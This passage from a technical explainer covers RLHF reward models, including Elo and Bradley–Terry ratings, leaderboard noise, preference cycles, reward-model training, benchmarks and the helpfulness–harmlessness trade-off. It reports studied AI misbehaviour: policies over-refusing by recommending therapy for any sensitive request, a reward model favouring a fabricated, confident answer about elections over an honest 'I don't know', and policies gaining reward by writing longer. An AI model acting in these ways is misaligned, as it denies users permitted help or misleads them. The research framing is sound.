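Bai and colleagues give the same conversion factor, but they write the rating difference in their win-rate formula as "Δ(Elo Score)" without specifying which rating to subtract from which. It has to be the opponent's rating minus the model's own. With the order reversed, the formula would give a model with a 174-point lead a win rate of only 27%.

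Chess organisations don't refit every rating after each game. They update the two players' ratings by

$$E_A \leftarrow E_A + K(y - p), \qquad E_B \leftarrow E_B - K(y - p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, $p$ is the predicted chance that A would win, and $K$ sets the size of the step. An unexpected result moves the ratings more than an expected one. As the Stanford slides explain, this is one step of gradient ascent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, using a single game.

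Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two players start at 1000, $K$ is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B's win is then a mild upset and moves each rating by about 17.5 points, so B finishes about 3 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to both games at once gives the players equal ratings.

Elo gives more weight to recent games, which suits chess because players improve and decline. A finished language model stays the same, so the order of the votes adds only noise. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the public site Arena started with Elo updates and later switched to a Bradley–Terry fit of all the votes. People often call both kinds of rating "Elo".

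Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe how Arena handled two of the problems above. It fixed the zero point by setting Mixtral 8x7B's rating to 1,114. It counted each tie as one win and one loss, and each decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model.

### Rating a model and scoring a response

An Arena rating summarises a whole model's wins over many prompts, while a reward model's score applies to one response to one prompt. Bai and colleagues describe win rates, Elo ratings and scores as conceptually interchangeable, which is true for a single pair of responses but can fail when we average over many pairs.

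Suppose one model always gives an answer that scores 1, while another gives an answer that scores 0 nine times out of ten and 20 the rest of the time. The erratic model has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but the steady model wins about 66% of their comparisons, because a win counts the same however large the gap in scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a milder example and show that maximising the average score can conflict with maximising the win rate even when Bradley–Terry describes people's preferences perfectly. A policy that was free to give its highest-scoring answer every time would maximise both, so the conflict arises only when something restricts the policy, as the KL penalty does.

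### How stable the public ratings are

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect on the fit because the actual result is far from the predicted one.

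This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes. Deleting two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing. The result also partly reflects how close the top two models were. In a set of almost 110,000 basketball games, removing 17 changed the top team. But the quality of the comparisons probably matters too. In MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes. Using AI judges instead of people did not make the rankings clearly more or less stable.

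Singh and colleagues tested the ratings more directly by entering two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, in Arena without telling the organisers. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising and the difference in rank is not evidence of a difference in quality. A 17-point lead predicts a win rate of only 52.4%.

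Developers can take advantage of this noise. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The highest of many noisy ratings is usually too high, even if every version is equally good, and real differences between versions add to the advantage. The size of the advantage is unclear. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

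### One scale, logistic noise and independent judgements

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one fixed quality and that this quality explains the result of every comparison. If so, the odds of C beating A must equal the odds of C beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating A. In the example, both of those are 73 to 27, or 2.70, so C should beat A with odds of $2.70 \times 2.70$, or about 7.3. The actual odds, 88 to 12, are also about 7.3, but only because the example was made up to fit the model. If C had beaten A only 60 times, no set of scores could have reproduced all three results.

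The model also assumes a particular kind of noise in labellers' judgments. In Sun and colleagues' account, each labeller sees an answer's true quality plus a personal error and picks whichever answer looks better. The result is Bradley–Terry if the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, or an older model proposed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 if it follows a normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader family, in which an answer's quality is a probability distribution instead of a single number.

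For most purposes, the choice between logistic and normal noise hardly matters. Given the two 73% results, Bradley–Terry predicts that C beats A 88% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 89%. The predictions differ more when answers are far apart in score. If the weakest answer is five such steps below the strongest, it should win about once in 145 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 900 under Thurstone's model.

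Bai and colleagues checked the logistic curve against real choices. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted probabilities that matched people's choices very well. When a model was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, people chose the higher-scoring reply slightly more often than it predicted. This supports the curve on average, at least for replies like those in the training data. It's weaker evidence for a single scale, because predictions that are too high for some pairs and too low for others can cancel out.

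Finally, the likelihood treats every comparison as independent, but many aren't. Suppose the 100 comparisons of A and B came from ten people who each judged the pair ten times and never changed their minds. The data would contain only ten opinions, and the calculated margin of error would be about a third of what it should be. The errors can also be systematic. If one group of people always prefers shorter answers, for instance, the fit averages over groups that disagree.

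### When preferences form a cycle

The assumption of a single scale fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scores can describe this, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Nobody has to be irrational for this to happen. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom has a consistent ranking:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
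|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the 18th century.

If labellers compare each pair equally often, every answer wins half of its comparisons. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the scores don't show the cycle, and the predicted win rate for each pair is 50% when the true figure is two-thirds.

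The problem is worse when some pairs are compared more often than others. Munos and colleagues prove that if Bradley–Terry can't reproduce people's preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the policy produces. In the running example, the starting policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so two-thirds of the comparisons between different answers are between A and B, and only a ninth are between B and C. With enough data, the fitted scores are 0.54 for C, 0.48 for A and 0 for B. The model then predicts that C beats B 63% of the time, though people choose C over B only a third of the time.

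Now suppose training moves the policy to probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the same three people judge a new batch. The fitted scores are now 0.54 for B, 0.07 for C and 0 for A. The highest-scoring answer has changed from C to B, even though the three people have the same preferences as before.

Scores can disagree with majorities even when there is no cycle. Suppose that out of 100 comparisons per pair, A beats B 51 times, A beats C 51 times and B beats C 99 times. A wins a majority against both B and C, but B gets the highest score because it has 148 total wins and A has 102. This isn't obviously a mistake, since B loses to A only narrowly and beats C almost every time, and some voting systems would also choose B.

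### Modelling pairs directly

Munos and colleagues propose dropping the scores. They train a model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first answer to the second. For the cycle, the model can learn a probability of two-thirds for each pair. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

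Without scores, there is no highest-scoring answer to aim for, so Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the cycle, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Against this policy, A wins half its comparisons with A, two-thirds with B and a third with C, which averages to half. B and C also win half the time. A policy that always gave A would lose two-thirds of the time to one that always gave C.

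They argue that the mixture also represents people better. When three scores are almost tied, a few extra votes can decide which answer a score-maximising policy gives every time, but they barely change the equilibrium. But each user still gets one answer, and a random choice among three may not suit that user better. Pairwise predictions are also less convenient than scores, because ranking 100 candidate answers takes 100 scores but up to 4,950 pairwise predictions.

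The experimental evidence is limited. On a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the best version of the method beat an ordinary RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues say this doesn't show that their method is superior, because the two approaches used different learned models of preference, which may have differed in quality. The result also doesn't show that cycles caused the difference. Their examples of cycles are constructed, and they say that whether people's preferences are cyclic is a long-standing research question.

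*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) connects both approaches to social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's votes. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) offers another way to train on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to scores.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend scores on different grounds. If a developer only wants to pick the best of several answers, the scores only need to rank them correctly, and the exact probabilities don't matter. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choice as 0, 1 and 50. Bradley–Terry is then one of several ways to get the order right.

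They tested a simpler alternative that ignores which answers were compared with each other. It labels every answer as a winner or a loser and trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. In the running example, C won 161 of its 200 comparisons, so its score is the natural logarithm of 161/39, or 1.42. B scores 0 and A scores −1.42, so the order is the same as before.

Across more than 12,000 training runs, they used each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. The classifier usually did better. Bradley–Terry was ahead only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and people disagree far more often than that. This is striking because in many runs the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. But all the labels came from an existing reward model with artificial errors added, so the data had a single underlying scale and no cycles. The reward models were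 also small and worked from precomputed summaries of the text.

The argument from order also has limits. When preferences form a cycle, no order is consistent with all of them. The size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the standard pipeline weighs the score against the KL penalty. Doubling every score preserves the order but has the same effect on training as halving the penalty.

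## The reward model: how it is built, trained and tested

A reward model computes a score from the text of an answer, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Developers build it from a language model, which already represents a lot about what a text means.

### From next-token prediction to a single score

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called a hidden state. Layer after layer updates this list using the tokens that came before. The last layer converts the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these become the next-token probabilities. To make a reward model, developers remove that last layer and put in one with a single output:

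$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, and $w$ and $b$ are new parameters learned during training. Developers compute the score from this hidden state because each hidden state depends only on the text up to its own token, so only the last one reflects the whole prompt and response.

Both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues built their reward models from their supervised fine-tuned models. The choice of starting model matters a lot. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several open language models and found that the starting model's strengths carried over to the reward model. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which is good at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than those built on Llama models ten times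 as large.

The reward model doesn't have to be as big as the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward models all had 6 billion. This saved computing power, and Ouyang and colleagues had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

### The loss for one pair

Training uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood from the previous section, turned into a loss to minimise. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

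$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose an untrained reward model scores C at 0.2 and A at 0.7, and a labeller has picked C over A. The model's predicted probability of that choice is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%, so the loss is $-\ln 0.38 = 0.97$. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, and a score for C 2 points above A's would give 0.13.

The gradient raises C's score and lowers A's, each with a strength of one minus the predicted probability that C is preferred. This strength is 0.62 for the untrained model and only 0.12 once C leads by 2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. In some of these pairs the labeller made the mistake, which is one reason noisy labels do harm.

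Ouyang and colleagues had to adapt this to rankings of four to nine responses. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight comparisons. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because it had in effect trained on the same response up to eight times. They solved this by putting all the comparisons from one ranking into the same batch element and averaging their losses, so that a long ranking counts no more than a short one. If the scores for C, B and A are 2, 1 and 0, the three losses are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.13, and the ranking contributes their average, 0.25. This also takes less computation, because nine responses need only nine passes through the network, whereas processing each comparison separately would take two passes per comparison.

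For the same reason, developers, including Bai and colleagues, have usually trained reward models for only one pass through the data. But Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best reward models for two passes, and the extra pass didn't inherently make a reward model worse for training a policy.

The loss determines only the differences between scores, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the trained scores before reinforcement learning to give the labellers' demonstrations an average of 0. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. A positive score then means roughly "better than a typical human answer", although the warning about comparing scores across prompts still applies.

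Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2 in 2023, to make use of labellers' ratings of how strongly they preferred a response:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ was larger when the labeller had marked a stronger preference and zero when the two responses were nearly equal. If C leads A by 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.69, the ordinary loss for a tie, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With the margin, a score gap no longer translates directly into a probability of winning. The margin gave Meta a small gain in accuracy, mostly on pairs with a clear winner. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew.

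### Practising on forum votes

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced preference model pretraining, an extra stage between ordinary pretraining and training on labellers' comparisons. The reward model first learns from the many votes on sites such as Stack Exchange to predict which of two posts people rated more highly. It then needs fewer labelled comparisons, which are expensive to collect, to reach a given accuracy. Bai and colleagues used the same stage for their reward models.

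The 2021 experiments used only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested the models on similar data. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. In a preliminary test, they trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The Stack Exchange version scored 84.4% on a standard benchmark, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A version trained only on the mathematics board scored 83.3%, so a good deal of what it learned from mathematical answers applied to other subjects.

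With more data, models of every size improved steadily at spotting answers with planted errors and well-written answers that were off topic. On questions with a known correct answer, mainly the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preferences, whether people's or AI judges', showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, because their models became more neutral about it as they grew, while some of the tests rewarded longer or more elaborate answers. If so, flat scores on those tests don't necessarily mean the models failed to improve.

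The pretraining still helped when the team then trained on human preference datasets. Gains were above 5% on many subtasks and above 10% on some when there were few human comparisons.

### Accuracy and its human ceiling

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the labeller picked. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. By those figures, doubling the model size improves accuracy roughly as much as tripling the data. Bai and colleagues also found roughly steady gains per doubling.

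Disagreement among labellers limits these gains. On news articles, which Stiennon and colleagues had not used for training, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labellers matched each other 66.9% of the time.

A reward model can agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other, so their agreement rate, often treated as the ceiling on its accuracy, can be too low. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer response C to response A. Two random labellers agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), while a reward model that always favours C agrees with a random labeller 80% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If they had split in the same proportion on every pair, a perfect predictor of the majority would reach about 84%. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, it would reach only 72.6%.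 Real data contains both kinds of pair, so the ceiling is probably between these two figures.

InstructGPT's reward models were close to the lower figure. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth, rotating which group was left out. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Most of what they had learned therefore applied to other people, at least those OpenAI had hired in the same way. The gap of about three points reflects the habits of particular labellers.

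### Whether the score gaps mean what they should

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. If C leads A by 10 points instead of 2, accuracy is the same, but the predicted probability that C wins rises from 88% to 99.995%. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often responses actually win.

To test this, Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by the difference in their scores and checked how often people had preferred the higher-scoring reply in each group. As the previous section reported, the results were close to the Bradley–Terry curve. That result covers replies like those in the training data, but reinforcement learning trains the model to produce replies that score higher than most of these.

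Bai and colleagues therefore also tested the model on only those pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold. Its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They give three reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contains fewer of them, and two good replies tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong. But it does mean that the reward model gives less guidance as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from further training, and saw this as a reason to collect new comparisons from the improved policy.

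### Length, style and confident errors

Average accuracy can hide consistent mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues looked for these by asking labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it said the wrong person had done something, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. By these tests, the model was sensitive to meaning and nearly as good as a person.

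The reward model did worse on edits that improved a summary by making it shorter. People preferred these edits 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored them higher only 62.6% of the time. People also did worse on these edits than on others, so part of the problem may come from labellers who favour longer summaries, but the reward model's drop was more than twice as large. A policy trained on this reward model can gain reward by writing more, a risk discussed in the section on over-optimisation.

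Bai and colleagues found a more worrying error with a set of test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their largest reward model, with 52 billion parameters, got 86% of the comparisons right. In three cases, however, it confidently preferred a polished, detailed but misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In the honest reply, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. In the other, it claimed to have searched and explained the Electoral College, but with 270 electors in total and 250 votes needed to win. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward model strongly favoured the false reply.

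Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have failed so badly because Anthropic's researchers had written both replies themselves, while the model had trained only on replies from language models. Three cases are also too few to show how common the error is. Still, the error is consistent with how workers made the comparisons. They often didn't check facts, so a reward model trained on their choices gets little training signal to score accuracy above polish.

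Bai and colleagues tested for gender bias by inserting matched words such as "mother" and "father" into sentences about 76 occupations. Scores varied as much between two words for the same gender as between words for different genders, so the test showed no substantial gender bias.

Style remains a problem in newer reward models. The RM-Bench benchmark pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and varies how each is presented. In its hard version, the correct answer is plain and the incorrect one is longer and more heavily formatted. Liu and colleagues tested their widely used open reward model from 2024, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. It scored 88.9% when style favoured the correct answer and 42.1%, worse than guessing, when style favoured the incorrect one. Their 2025 model, trained on the 26 million curated pairs described earlier, scored 97.0% and 86.5%. Better data can therefore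 remove most of this bias, at least as this benchmark measures it.

### Benchmarks and what improves them

The first widely used public test, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Reward models soon scored above 90% on it, but Liu and colleagues found that raising the score from about 80% to more than 90% did not reliably improve results on other tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse policies after training.

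RewardBench 2 is harder than the first version, and reward models typically scored about 20 points lower on it. For each prompt, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so random guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between real users and chatbots, to keep them separate from the tests that developers later run on the trained policies. The six categories include mathematics, factual accuracy and precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

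One category, called Ties, tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally correct. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every incorrect one, and by more than the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct colours. Otherwise training might push the policy more strongly towards always answering "red" than away from answering "beige".

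In 2025, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 led this benchmark with an average of 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stayed on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions. It is an ordinary reward model trained with the plain pairwise loss, and it beat models nine times its size. Liu and colleagues also reviewed other teams' changes to the loss and architecture of an older Skywork model, and none had beaten the original on average.

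The improvement came from the data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small dataset that Liu and colleagues started with gave no gain. In an early version of the project, about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues also recovered some value from pairs that had failed the checks by swapping the winner and the loser. Annotators raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, search engines and AI assistants.

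### Reward models that write out a judgement

A conventional reward model produces its score in one pass, without first working through a proof or checking a claim. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write, so it can compare two answers in words before giving a verdict. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest effort setting, while Liu and colleagues' Skywork model scored 80.0%. The Skywork model did better on knowledge questions, which require less reasoning.

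Papers differ in how they turn a written verdict into a reward. *RRC* (2026) asks the judge to rank responses and builds the rewards from the ranking, on the grounds that these models are better at ranking than scoring. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines a model that writes its judgements with a conventional reward model. The first writes criteria, an evaluation of each response and a score out of ten. The second reads all of this and computes its own score from the hidden state just before each written number.

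The evidence is mixed on whether a judge that reasons before giving its verdict trains a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reasoning judges with verdict-only judges on creative writing, in sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as a proxy for human preferences. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with this model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. At their peaks, the policies trained with verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which predicts a 67% win rate.

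The same pattern appeared between two versions of a reasoning judge from a single training run. The earlier version, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the later one, with 82.3%.

These results suggest that accuracy on a fixed set of examples was a poor guide to which judge would train the better policy. They don't establish that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two kinds of judge also had different training methods. The model standing in for human taste was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have made the same mistakes as the verdict-only judges. When a different, larger model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred the verdict-only side in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the winning policy's stories began with the same line, and few readers would call that good creative writing.

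As a remedy, *R-Align* (2026) suggests checking the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. Across several generative reward models, accuracy on three benchmarks correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the quality of the trained policies. A measure that also took the written reasons into account correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). The comparison included models trained with the paper's own method, so the result needs testing on judges from elsewhere.

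### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why accuracy is not enough. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the policy's own responses. If the reward model gives them all nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the scores rank the responses perfectly.

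The running example shows the effect. The policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose their true values are 0, 1 and 2. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and its scores differ widely only on gibberish that the policy never writes. It ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1, wrongly ranking B above C.

Training raises or lowers an answer according to its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. For A, this is $0.6 \times (0 - 0.005) = -0.003$ with the accurate model and $0.6 \times (0 - 0.7) = -0.42$ with the flawed one. Across all three answers, the average true value at first rises about 140 times as fast with the flawed model. But the flawed model eventually leads the policy to always give B, whose true value is 1, while the accurate model would lead it to C, whose true value is 2, given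 enough time.

Razin and colleagues measure the separation with the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean when the policy generates the responses. The variance is 0.000045 for the accurate model here and 0.81 for the flawed one. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of $-1/3$. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

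To test the theory, they used an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several substitute reward models. They put all the scores on a common scale so that multiplying them by a constant couldn't affect the result. One artificial substitute kept exactly the same order as the ground truth but had scores that were closer together.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
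|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the substitute reward models worked better than training on the ground truth. After one pass, improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The second correlation is negative largely because the artificial model was included, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, the inaccurate reward models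 stopped improving the policy sooner, and the true reward could fall.

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single reward model is best for training every policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several policies. The role of variance also helps explain why accuracy matters more in some uses than in others. When a reward model is used to pick the best of several responses, only the order of its scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

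Malik and colleagues found the same contrast on a larger scale. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with results from picking the best of 16 responses. They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse, because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than simply download that reward model.

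Newer accuracy measures are meant to take account of how harmful each of a reward model's errors is to training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained policies with 13 reward models and found that one such measure predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did. But it concludes that there is still no robust way to tell in advance which reward model will train the best policy.

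## One score for several goals and many people

An answer can be both helpful and dangerous, and two labellers can disagree without either making a mistake. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so training it settles these conflicts, often without anyone having decided how.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues had workers pick the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmful one in another. In the harm task, workers tried to provoke the model into misbehavior such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and the team trained reward models to score the chosen reply lower. The team varied the mix of the two datasets from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, always using a total of 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on one goal alone did much worse than chance on the other.

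A model that had learned nothing relevant would get about half the comparisons right, so this one had learned something that was wrong for the other goal. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and one reply gives instructions while the other refuses. Training on helpfulness alone favours replies that do what the user asked, so the model scores the instructions higher and gets the harmlessness comparison wrong.

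In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) ran a similar test on the published data and found a milder conflict in one direction. Their harmlessness-only model got 49.5% of the helpfulness comparisons right, about what guessing would get. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, the helpfulness-only model scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness-only model 3.7%, and a model trained on both datasets 25.1%.

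Mixing the data worked better in larger models. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both goals may first classify the request and then score the reply accordingly, and that larger models do this more reliably. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its original weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The conflict seems fairly specific to these two goals, since adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not reduce the large models' accuracy.

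### Why the 2022 models recommended therapy

A reward model that handled both goals still didn't guarantee a sensible policy. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues blamed this partly on how they had collected the harmlessness data. Workers picked the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from there, so it got worse with each turn. By the second turn, both replies followed an exchange that had already gone wrong, and the preferred one only had to be less harmful than the other. After the first turn, the comparisons contained almost no evidence about how to handle a harmful request well, though the data had plenty about what to avoid. The team wanted the model to be a "hostage negotiator" that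 would explain why the request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it.

A flat refusal was much easier to learn, because the policy only had to recognise a sensitive request, and it earned a very high harmlessness score. The policies' harmlessness scores reached the top end of the scores in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores stayed within the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the policies too far towards harmlessness and not far enough towards helpfulness.

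Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem, though traces of the old behaviour remained in the final model. The balance between the goals therefore depended on the mixture of prompts as well as on the reward model.

The researchers originally asked workers to pick the worst reply to a harmful request, so that workers could explore the model's weaknesses fully. For future data, the researchers planned to ask for the best one instead. However, in an early trial, some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and also choose the least harmful reply.

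### Two reward models and a threshold

Meta kept the goals apart for longer. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, it trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, using comparisons that labellers had made under separate guidelines. During reinforcement learning it combined them with a rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

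Both scores here lie between 0 and 1. Take an untagged prompt and a very helpful response, with a helpfulness score of 0.95. If its safety score is 0.20, it gets 0.95. If its safety score is 0.10, it gets 0.10. A simple average would give 0.575 and 0.525, so a policy could make up for a drop in safety with a little more helpfulness. Under Meta's rule, no amount of helpfulness makes up for a safety score below the threshold. (Meta then rescaled the result to balance it against the KL penalty.)

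How well the threshold works depends on the safety model's accuracy. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it.

It is less clear whether the goals needed two networks. The table shows each model's accuracy on all test pairs and on the pairs where labellers marked one response as significantly better.

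| Reward model | Safety, all pairs | Safety, clear pairs | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

Neither the helpfulness model nor the safety model did worse than chance on the other's goal, probably because Meta had mixed some of the other goal's data into each training set. The helpfulness model was nearly as good at judging safety as the safety model. Properly measuring the benefit of separation would require comparing both with a single model trained on all the data. But whatever their accuracy, two scores let a developer move the threshold without collecting new comparisons.

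### What a comparison leaves out

Disagreement between people is harder to separate, because the usual training data doesn't record who made each comparison. Suppose 100 labellers compare answers X and Y. Sixty gain 1 unit more from X, and forty gain 5 units more from Y. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, X wins 60 comparisons and Y wins 40. The fitted score for X is then higher by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, even though the total benefit favours Y by 200 units to 60.

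The fit would be the same whether the forty gained 500 units from Y or a hundredth of a unit, and more comparisons of this sort wouldn't help.

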